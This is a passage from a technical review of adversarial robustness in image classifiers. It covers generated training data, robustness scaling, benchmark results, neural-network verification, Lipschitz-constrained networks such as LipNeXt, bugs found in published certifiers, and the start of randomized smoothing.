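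The cause isn't fully settled, but a shortage of data is probably part of it. To classify a picture correctly under attack, the network has to give the correct label throughout a small region around it. With only 50,000 training pictures, it can do this by bending its decision boundary around each one, and those bends may not suit new pictures. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' result that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one.

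Generated pictures can supply those examples. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 can produce millions of new pictures of each class. Although it learned from the same photographs, its pictures fill some of the gaps between them. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated pictures in training and tested the resulting networks with 40 steps of PGD, a somewhat weaker attack than AutoAttack.

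| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

They always tested the final network instead of stopping training near peak robustness, so robust overfitting may have lowered the first row's score. Vision transformers also need a lot of data, so a convolutional network might have gained less from the extra pictures. But the last row shows that generated pictures can almost completely replace real ones in this experiment.

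Longer training could help again when models trained on generated images. Wu and colleagues' larger transformer reached 72.2% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs and 75.0% after 10,000. An epoch here means training on as many examples as the original dataset contains.

### How far can more data and computing go?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures. They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test pictures:

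loss = A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones. If the resemblance is poor, extra computing should go mainly into a larger network, but if it is close, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate.

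The fits suggested that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their datasets. The previous record-holder had 267 million weights and a robust accuracy of about 71%. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% with only 79 million weights. Their largest network reached 73.7%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. Its training used 300 million different generated pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By their estimation method, that is roughly a fortieth of the computation used to train Llama 7B, an early language model, although this network only sorts tiny pictures into ten classes.

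The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to running 25,000 of the leading processors of the time for about 3,000 years.

This estimate extends the fitted curve to about a billion times the computing actually used, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. It also assumes the same kind of network and training method. The finding of diminishing returns is more reliable, since the record rose by only about three percentage points even with a larger computing budget and a more efficient recipe.

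### Pictures that no longer show their original class

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacks changed what the picture shows. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled these pictures, and the three people also rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the original versions and were about 25 percentage points more accurate on average.

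Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some had become too ambiguous to recognise. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had apparently made the picture look like a different object to people too.

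If people could correctly label all 7,371 attacked pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%. This is close to the predicted plateau but doesn't confirm the prediction, and the match could be partly a coincidence. Three researchers on the project are a very small sample, they didn't label those 7,371 pictures, and some of the originals were hard to recognise even before the attack.

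The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label, and the invalid pictures violate that assumption. Risse and colleagues had found that the closest two CIFAR-10 pictures with different labels were much further apart than 8/255. But an attacker can sometimes make a blurry deer look like a horse with a change within the budget, because the result doesn't have to match another picture in the dataset. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% instead of 73.7%, but most of its failures would remain.

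The problem also grows as networks become more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily. A robust network may change its answer only when the picture has begun to look like something else, whereas an ordinary network changes its answer after a meaningless adjustment.

### The best scores

The table gives the leading results for ℓ∞ attacks, with budgets of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The last column is the lowest robust accuracy listed on RobustBench, including results from adaptive attacks.

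| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76% | 74.97% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
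| CIFAR-100 | The same network with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 82.45% | 44.07% | – |
| ImageNet | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | – |

*VanillaBench* ranks networks by AutoAttack alone, which makes MeanSparse the leader on all three datasets. Researchers add this operation to a network after adversarial training. It finds the average of each internal feature over the training data, then replaces values close to the average with the average itself. If a feature averages 0.40 and the cutoff is 0.05, a value of 0.43 becomes 0.40 but 0.48 stays the same. The idea is that small variations around the average contribute little to clean accuracy but let an attacker's many small changes through.

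It also hides gradients, because any value within the cutoff produces the same output. The gradient there is zero, so PGD gets no information from it. The usual workaround is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the approximate gradient method that Athalye and colleagues had used against thermometer encoding.

RobustBench reports that the MeanSparse network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when BPDA was added to two of AutoAttack's methods. The original network, without MeanSparse, has 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench also reports a fall to just below the original network's score. The apparent gains therefore seem to have come from gradient masking. However, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) describes a network with a similar thresholding operation and reports that its robustness stayed stable under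 BPDA.

The ImageNet score of 62.12% was measured with AutoAttack alone, and the CIFAR results give reason to doubt that MeanSparse contributes to it. An adversarially trained Swin-L, a large transformer, scored 62.3% without MeanSparse on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. The sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, so this doesn't settle which model is better, but it suggests that a robust accuracy of about 60% is realistic.

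Wu and colleagues' transformer may be the best CIFAR-10 network so far. It has no operation that obviously hides gradients, and its clean accuracy is two points higher than the WideResNet's. But its scores come from Wu and colleagues' own tests, and it isn't in RobustBench's top three, although its AutoAttack score would have placed it there.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The robust network's clean accuracy of 93.7% is lower than that of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which reach 99.5%. It misclassifies 632 of 10,000 pictures, compared with about 50 for the best ordinary classifier. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 robust models on RobustBench, and also compares each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

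| Dataset and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap using exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

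The gap to the best standard model shows how much accuracy someone would give up by choosing an adversarially trained classifier. But it overstates the effect of adversarial training, since the best standard models often have better designs or were trained on huge additional datasets. The matched comparison removes much of this difference and, except for ℓ2 attacks, leaves an average accuracy loss of roughly 8 to 17 points.

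Even the matched figures are approximate. About half of the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a result for an ordinarily trained model with the same architecture. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Some robust models also trained on extra or generated images that their ordinary counterparts didn't have, which could make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

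The averages include many old models, and newer ones do better. Among the ten most robust models for each dataset, the average gap to the best standard model is 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. Part of the accuracy loss therefore came from training methods that researchers have since improved, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' argument that the data don't force a trade-off. None of the 186 robust models was as accurate as the best standard model, but two had a clean accuracy about 0.4 points higher than standard models of matched architecture, one in the ℓ2 group on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet.

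### Attacks absent from training

Adversarial training prepares a network for a particular threat model, and its protection can fail against attacks with a larger budget. Durgule's network, trained at a budget of 0.1, failed on most pictures at 0.2.

A model that resists attacks in one norm can still be vulnerable to attacks in another. For example, if two linear models have absolute weights that add up to 30.72, an ℓ∞ attacker can lower either model's score by the same amount. Suppose the first model spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, and the second over only 300. An attacker who may change just 50 values, but by up to 0.5 each, can lower the first model's score by 0.25 and the second's by 2.56. ℓ∞ training pushes a linear model towards the second arrangement, since it favours a few strong signals over many faint ones. In this example, ℓ∞ robustness gives no protection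 against an attack that changes a few pixels a lot, and ℓ∞ training may even make that attack easier.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests an attack on ImageNet classifiers that may change only 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a standard 224 × 224 picture. On 500 pictures, the strongest version reduced the accuracy of two ResNet50s to 7.4% and 7.8%, while an older attack reduced it to about 11%. The two networks appear to be the ℓ∞-trained models with the same names on RobustBench. The researchers chose the best version of their attack using the same 500 pictures, so its advantage over the older one may be slightly exaggerated, but both attacks removed most of the networks' accuracy.

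A person would still recognise most photographs with 50 altered pixels. Training against several kinds of attack can protect a classifier more broadly, but the designer has to anticipate each kind, and each one adds computation to training.

### Do robust networks see as people do?

Robust networks might categorize pictures as people do, since they rely less on patterns that people don't notice, and attacks on them sometimes mislead people too. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this on pictures that made robust networks disagree with each other.

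The researchers used four ImageNet networks adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and eight classes, such as lion, golden retriever and race car. For each picture, they chose two networks and gave each a different target class. A search program adjusted the input to an image generator until each network confidently classified the picture as its target, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. The program used only the networks' outputs, so gradient masking couldn't affect it. Sixty people then each judged a share of the resulting 1,008 pictures, choosing between the two target classes, with ten people judging each picture.

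When tested on the pictures designed to target them, the networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, depending on the network. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when people said they were certain, the networks did no better than chance.

This result shows that no network was closer to human judgement than the others, not that the networks' judgements are unrelated to ours. The two networks always disagree about these pictures, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. Average agreement with people across the four networks therefore had to be 50%. One network could still have matched people much better than the others, as Reznik and colleagues confirmed with a simulation.

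Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures provide a better comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks' robust accuracy had no clear relation to how often they agreed with people. The pictures were still chosen because they confused robust networks, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

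Reznik and colleagues didn't include ordinary networks in this comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the networks closer to human judgement. They cite earlier experiments on smaller pictures in which people tended to agree with a robust network over an ordinary one. Adversarial training may therefore help, but it only teaches a network to give the same answer for pictures within a small distance of each training picture. The pictures in this study could be much farther away, where the training doesn't determine which class is right.

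## What can be proved by bounding the network itself?

A picture that survives every known attack may still fail under a new one. One way to prove that no attack within the budget can succeed is to use the network's weights to calculate the most that the network's scores could change.

### Robust, provably robust and correct

Brau and colleagues point out that how robust a network is and how easily its robustness can be proved are separate properties. An adversarially trained network may be very hard to fool without there being any practical way to prove it. For the linear cat-or-dog model from the first section, a short formula gives the exact distance from each picture to the boundary, but those distances would be tiny if the model's scores were small.

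A proof of robustness also shows only that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently labels a picture of a cat "dog", a certificate may guarantee that every nearby picture gets the label "dog" too. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, which counts a test picture only if the network classifies it correctly and its certified radius is at least as large as the budget. The true value then lies between two numbers that people can measure:

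certified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

### Why complete verification is hard

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a picture and a budget, and tries to establish whether any change within the budget alters the decision. Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" instead.

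A simple, complete method for verifying a ReLU network is to check every combination of which ReLUs pass on their input and which output zero, but this is far too slow. For each combination, the network is a linear function, and a standard optimisation program can quickly find its lowest margin. But 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. The small ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, are this size. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the original attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

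Faster methods exist, but probably none that is fast in every case, because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, you have to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, for example "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves all large puzzles quickly. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems that turns such puzzles into networks. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Two kinds of expression are enough to build one:

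broken clause = ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C)

undecided variable = ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1)

For inputs of 0 or 1, the upper expression is 1 if the choices break the clause and 0 if they satisfy it. The lower one is 0 when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be 0 rules out the values in between. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes all these expressions zero at once. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

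Ordinary pictures are usually easier to verify than this worst case. When the perturbation budget is small, many ReLUs can't switch between passing on their input and outputting zero, so the verifier has to consider both possibilities only for the rest, which researchers call unstable.

### Intervals, lines and cases

The cheapest way to bound a network is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with the range that each pixel value may take and works out the range of every number in the network, one layer at a time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes each range as a centre μ and a radius r. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, the step is:

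new centre = W × μ + b

new radius = |W| × r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, because in the worst case every input moves in the harmful direction at once. For a ReLU, the program applies the ReLU to both ends of the range, so −0.2 to 0.4 becomes 0 to 0.4. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes a version in which the program finally bounds the difference between the correct label's score and each other label's score. If all the lower bounds on these differences are positive, no attack within the budget can succeed.

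If some aren't positive, the picture may still be robust, because the intervals are often much too wide. Suppose a network copies its input x into two units and subtracts one from the other, so its output is always 0. If x can move by up to ε, IBP gives each copy the range x − ε to x + ε, and gives their difference the range −2ε to 2ε, because it treats the copies as if one could rise while the other fell. In a deep network, such errors can build up from layer to layer.

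Linear bound propagation avoids this error by keeping track of how each number depends on the input. It encloses every unit between two linear functions of the pixel values instead of two fixed numbers. In the subtraction network, both copies are exactly x, so the difference is exactly 0. Errors enter only at the unstable ReLUs, whose bent graph the method has to enclose between straight lines. For a ReLU whose input z lies between −0.2 and 0.4, the lines are:

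α × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 0.2) × 0.4 ÷ 0.6

Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, and the program can search for the value that makes the final bound tightest.

When even the best lines are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases. Suppose an attacker can change one brightness value by t, anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, and the margin works out as:

margin = 0.03 + a − b, where a = ReLU(t) and b = ReLU(t − 0.1)

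Since a is never smaller than b, the margin never falls below 0.03 and the picture is robust. IBP gives a lower bound of only −0.07, because it allows b to reach 0.1 while a is 0. Linear bounds give −0.02 at best, which is closer but still no proof. The verifier then splits on the sign of t:

- If t is at most 0, then a and b are both 0, and the margin is 0.03.
- If t is at least 0, then a is exactly t, and the upper line for b is t ÷ 2. The margin is therefore at least 0.03 + t ÷ 2.

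Both cases give a positive bound, so one split completes the proof. In a larger network, the program keeps splitting, one ReLU at a time, until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. In the worst case it has to go through every combination, but good linear bounds often settle a case long before that.

This combination currently works best. In the July 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues organised, 13 tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Each tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs linear bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers describe as "vibe-coded", came second with 3,108.

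Most of the competition's networks are small by current standards. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) noted in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that the segmentation networks in such competitions, which label every pixel of a picture, had fewer than a million weights. Unstable ReLUs are an obstacle as well as size. One of the 2026 problem sets came from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The rewritten network is exactly as robust as the original but harder to verify.

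### Training a network so that it can be verified

The way a network computes its scores affects how easily a verifier can bound them, so it makes sense to train networks to be easier to bound. Certified training calculates the loss from the worst scores that the bounds allow, instead of from an attacked picture. Unlike the loss in adversarial training, this loss can't be lower than the true worst case, so a low value on a picture guarantees that the loss stays low under every allowed change to that picture.

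*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that all recent leading methods are built around IBP. Although IBP gives the loosest kind of bound, a network trained with it can learn weights that keep the intervals narrow, for instance by not subtracting quantities that nearly cancel. Restricting the weights this way leaves the network fewer ways to be accurate, so a method called MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the IBP loss and an ordinary adversarial loss.

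For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on each, using 10,000 test pictures and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. TinyImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer classes. The CNN-7 network, which *CTBENCH* (2024) describes as the usual choice in this research, has seven convolutional and linear layers.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Not settled in time |
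|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Kaulen describes these networks as state of the art. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best one has a certified robust accuracy of 35.5%, less than half of the roughly 74% that the best adversarially trained networks keep under attack. The verifier's limits account for little of this gap, since the figure would rise only to 36.8% if every picture it failed to settle were robust. Certified training has produced a network that is much less accurate even on clean pictures, at 57.2% compared with 93.7% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

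At 2/255 the verifier matters more. The wide network has a lower certified score than the narrow one, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, against at most 72.6% for the narrow network, so these results don't show which is more robust. Ladner and colleagues warn that verification is becoming a bottleneck, since a better network has limited practical value if its guarantees take too long to establish.

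### A limit on how fast the scores can change

A verifier has to examine the network again for every picture. You can avoid this by finding a single limit, the Lipschitz constant L, on how fast the scores can change for any picture. If an attacker changes a picture by an ℓ2 distance of δ, the list of scores moves by an ℓ2 distance of at most L × δ.

To turn this into a certificate, consider how an attacker would use that movement. Only two scores matter for overtaking the leader, the top one and a rival's. The most damaging move lowers the top score by some amount s and raises the rival's by the same s. The length of that move is √(s² + s²), or s√2, so s can be at most L × δ ÷ √2. The margin shrinks by 2s, or at most √2 × L × δ. The decision can't change while this is smaller than the margin the picture started with, which gives:

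certified radius = margin ÷ (L × √2)

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.354. That covers a budget of 72/255 (0.282) but not 108/255 (0.424). A single run of the network produces both the decision and its certificate. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000, which made PGD fail in an earlier example, doesn't change the radius because it multiplies both the margin and L by 1,000.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in the worst direction reduces it to zero. By the formula above, its L must be at least about 100. A network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on this picture, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. Its margin is a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but its boundary is guaranteed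 to be more than three times as far away.

Finding L for a network after ordinary training is difficult. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note that computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT, even for shallow ReLU networks. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper limit and takes little computation. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weights, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any list of numbers. A ReLU's constant is 1 because it never increases the difference between two inputs.

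The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. Ten such pairs still change nothing, but the product exceeds a million. Semidefinite programming, a more elaborate kind of optimisation, gives tighter bounds, but ul Abdeen and colleagues report that the standard method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of activation units.

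### Building the limit into the network

The alternative is to design every layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which guarantees L ≤ 1 for the whole network. Dividing each layer's weights by their spectral norm achieves this, but the resulting layer may preserve differences in one direction while shrinking them in others. If ten layers each halve a difference, they reduce it, and the margin it could have produced, to about a thousandth.

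Orthogonal layers avoid this loss. They rotate or mirror a list of numbers without changing its length, so they preserve the distance between any two inputs. The product of the layers' constants is then the exact constant of the linear part. Some networks also replace the ReLU, which discards negative values, with functions that keep the list's length, such as sorting or taking absolute values.

Ordinary training would soon destroy this property. Starting from a two-number layer that changes nothing, a step that adds 0.1 to one of the off-diagonal weights and subtracts 0.1 from the other gives a layer that turns the list by about 0.1 radians but also lengthens it by 0.5%. Brau and colleagues sort the remedies into three groups:

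- A penalty in the loss pulls the weights back towards an orthogonal matrix, though never quite all the way.
- A formula converts unrestricted numbers into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, the program could learn an angle and calculate the rotation from it.
- The training procedure itself moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another, so a step turns the layer instead of adding to its weights.

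A limit on L helps little if the margins are small, and ordinary training doesn't enlarge them relative to L. The loss therefore has to reward a margin of at least √2 × L × ε on each picture. Limiting L need not rule out a good classifier. Yang and colleagues' robust classifier, described earlier, has scores that change slowly everywhere. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that suitably designed networks with L ≤ 1 can approximate any single score function with the same limit as closely as desired, though they know of no such proof for several scores at once.

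Transformers are harder to limit because standard attention, the operation that lets each part of the input draw on the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention computes a weighted average of its inputs, but the weights themselves depend on products of those inputs. Suppose that there are only two inputs, t and B, and that every learned weight is 1. The output for t is then:

output = p × t + (1 − p) × B, where p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(t × (B − t)))

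At t = 0, the two inputs have equal weight, and the output changes at a rate of 0.5 + B² ÷ 4. This rate is 25.5 if B is 10 and about 2,500 if B is 100, so no constant bounds it for every input. You can bound it by restricting the inputs or by replacing the products with another measure, such as squared distances. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

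### LipNeXt

For years, Lipschitz networks were small and did poorly on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) tried to change this in *LipNeXt* with a design that can grow to two billion weights while keeping L ≤ 1.

A network for images has to combine information from neighbouring positions, and it normally does this with convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that treats each channel (one number per position) separately preserves all distances only if it shifts the channel by a fixed number of positions, perhaps reversing the sign, and does nothing else. This holds if whatever leaves the image on one side comes back on the other. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, moves some of them one position left, right, up or down, applies further orthogonal steps, and then replaces some of the values with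 their absolute values. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs.

Training moves along the set of orthogonal matrices. The exact formula for such a step is an infinite series, which takes a lot of computation, but large networks learn in very small steps, so Hu and colleagues keep only the first few terms. For the 0.1-radian turn above, the terms they would keep reduce the error in length from 0.5% to less than 0.001%. At the end of each epoch, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one so small errors can't accumulate.

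The table gives clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy for three ℓ2 budgets. BRONet was the previous leader.

| Dataset and network | Generated pictures | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (256 million weights) | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet (68 million) | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (512 million) | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
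| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt (512 million) | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 5.5 points higher than BRONet's and only a point below the 93.7% reached by Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Its lead over BRONet shrinks to about one point at the two larger budgets, although it has more than seven times as many weights. Training data matters at least as much as size. Without generated pictures in the training data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting.

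On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at ε = 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million weights, reached 40.7% certified accuracy using generated pictures for training, which LipNeXt didn't use here. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for ε = 1, a perturbation size more common in research on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture. Their model reaches 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, while a much smaller earlier network reached 14.2% certified accuracy. In tests on 400 of the classes, certified accuracy kept rising from 22.9% to 30.0% as they widened the network, but levelled off at about 27% when they made it deeper.

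These budgets are small. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture can change each value by only 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness level. With 108/255, the change is still only about 2/255. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74, four times the largest in the table, to guarantee that a picture withstands every ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. LipNeXt's 55.8% and the 35.5% from certified training therefore measure robustness to different sets of attacks, and comparing them does not show which method is better.

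Lipschitz certificates have a clear advantage in speed, especially when a network makes many decisions at once. Massena and colleagues applied them to the segmentation of street scenes. An attacker has one budget for the whole picture, so flipping one pixel's label leaves less for the others. If three pixels have certified radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the budget is 0.25, the attacker can flip at most two, because 0.1² + 0.2² is below 0.25² but adding 0.3² exceeds it. By sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the squares, a program can bound the damage to a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in less than a tenth of a second. Massena and colleagues measured this as about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing, with comparable certificates.

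### When the certifier itself is wrong

A certificate rests on a theorem about exact numbers, but the program that calculates it makes rounding errors and may have bugs. A certifier is sound if it never certifies a decision that a change within the budget could alter. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the published code for globally-robust networks, a well-known Lipschitz method, and found three ways to make it certify decisions that weren't robust.

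The most striking example involved a bug in the code that computes the Lipschitz constant. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary, fragile network on handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes essentially cancel out, so the network was as fragile as before, but the code now calculated a tiny constant. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, this gave a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 test pictures. They found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the certified pictures. Someone could use this trick to publish a fragile model with a high certified accuracy.

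Another bug made the code certify a decision at any budget when all the scores were equal, although the margin was zero and the slightest change could have altered the label. An attacker who knew the weights could search for such an input. The last bug was in rounding. When the weights were very small, the computed constant was rounded to 0, which made the certified radius unlimited.

Even without bugs, the usual way of calculating a spectral norm isn't sound. The power method starts with a random list of numbers, applies the layer to it repeatedly and measures how much the list stretches. If a layer doubles one number and leaves another unchanged, its true norm is 2. Starting from the list (0.1, 1), the estimates are 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98. They approach 2 from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. An estimate of 1.19 would inflate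 the radius by 68%. Starting from (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 1 however long the method ran.

Tobler and colleagues instead used a method called Gram iteration, which works on the whole matrix and approaches the norm from above, so it is safe to stop after any iteration. For the same layer it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, and used exact fractions rather than rounded numbers.

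This rigour barely reduced the number of certificates. On a network for handwritten digits at a budget of 0.3, the new certifier covered 95.74% of the test pictures, compared with 95.76% for the unverified code. The share that survived several attacks was only 1.72 percentage points higher, so even a perfect certifier could not have covered many more. But the certifier handles only simple ReLU networks with fully connected layers and no added constants, and some problems with rounding remain. On CIFAR-10, such a network reached 57.7% clean accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy at a budget of 0.141 (36/255), far below LipNeXt's reported results at the same budget.

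Nobody has yet checked LipNeXt's certificates in this way. LipNeXt's training uses low-precision arithmetic and approximate steps, and Brau and colleagues caution that its limit on L therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole process, not just of the final calculation. This is a reason to test the certificates independently, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

Verifiers can have similar faults. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. To catch false proofs, the organisers included networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, and others with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with attacks such as PGD.

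They also tightened a rule about rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool could prove a network safe while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the limits, and it can overturn another tool's proof only if its output also meets the required conditions exactly. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require a written proof for every claim of safety. Anyone could then check the proof with a separate program instead of trusting the verifier.

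## What can be proved by voting over noisy copies of the input?

Verifiers and Lipschitz bounds are hard to apply to large networks because they work from the network's weights. Randomized smoothing uses only the labels the network predicts. It runs a classifier, known as the base classifier, on many copies of a picture with random noise added, and returns the label that gets the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) how large an ℓ2 change to the picture can be without changing the winning label. Their proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to networks far too large for a verifier.

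### From a vote to a radius

The noise is Gaussian. A program adds to each pixel value a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. To certify a picture, Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label, say "cat", as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for "cat".
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on the vote share p, the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy "cat". The chance that this bound is too high is at most 0.1%.
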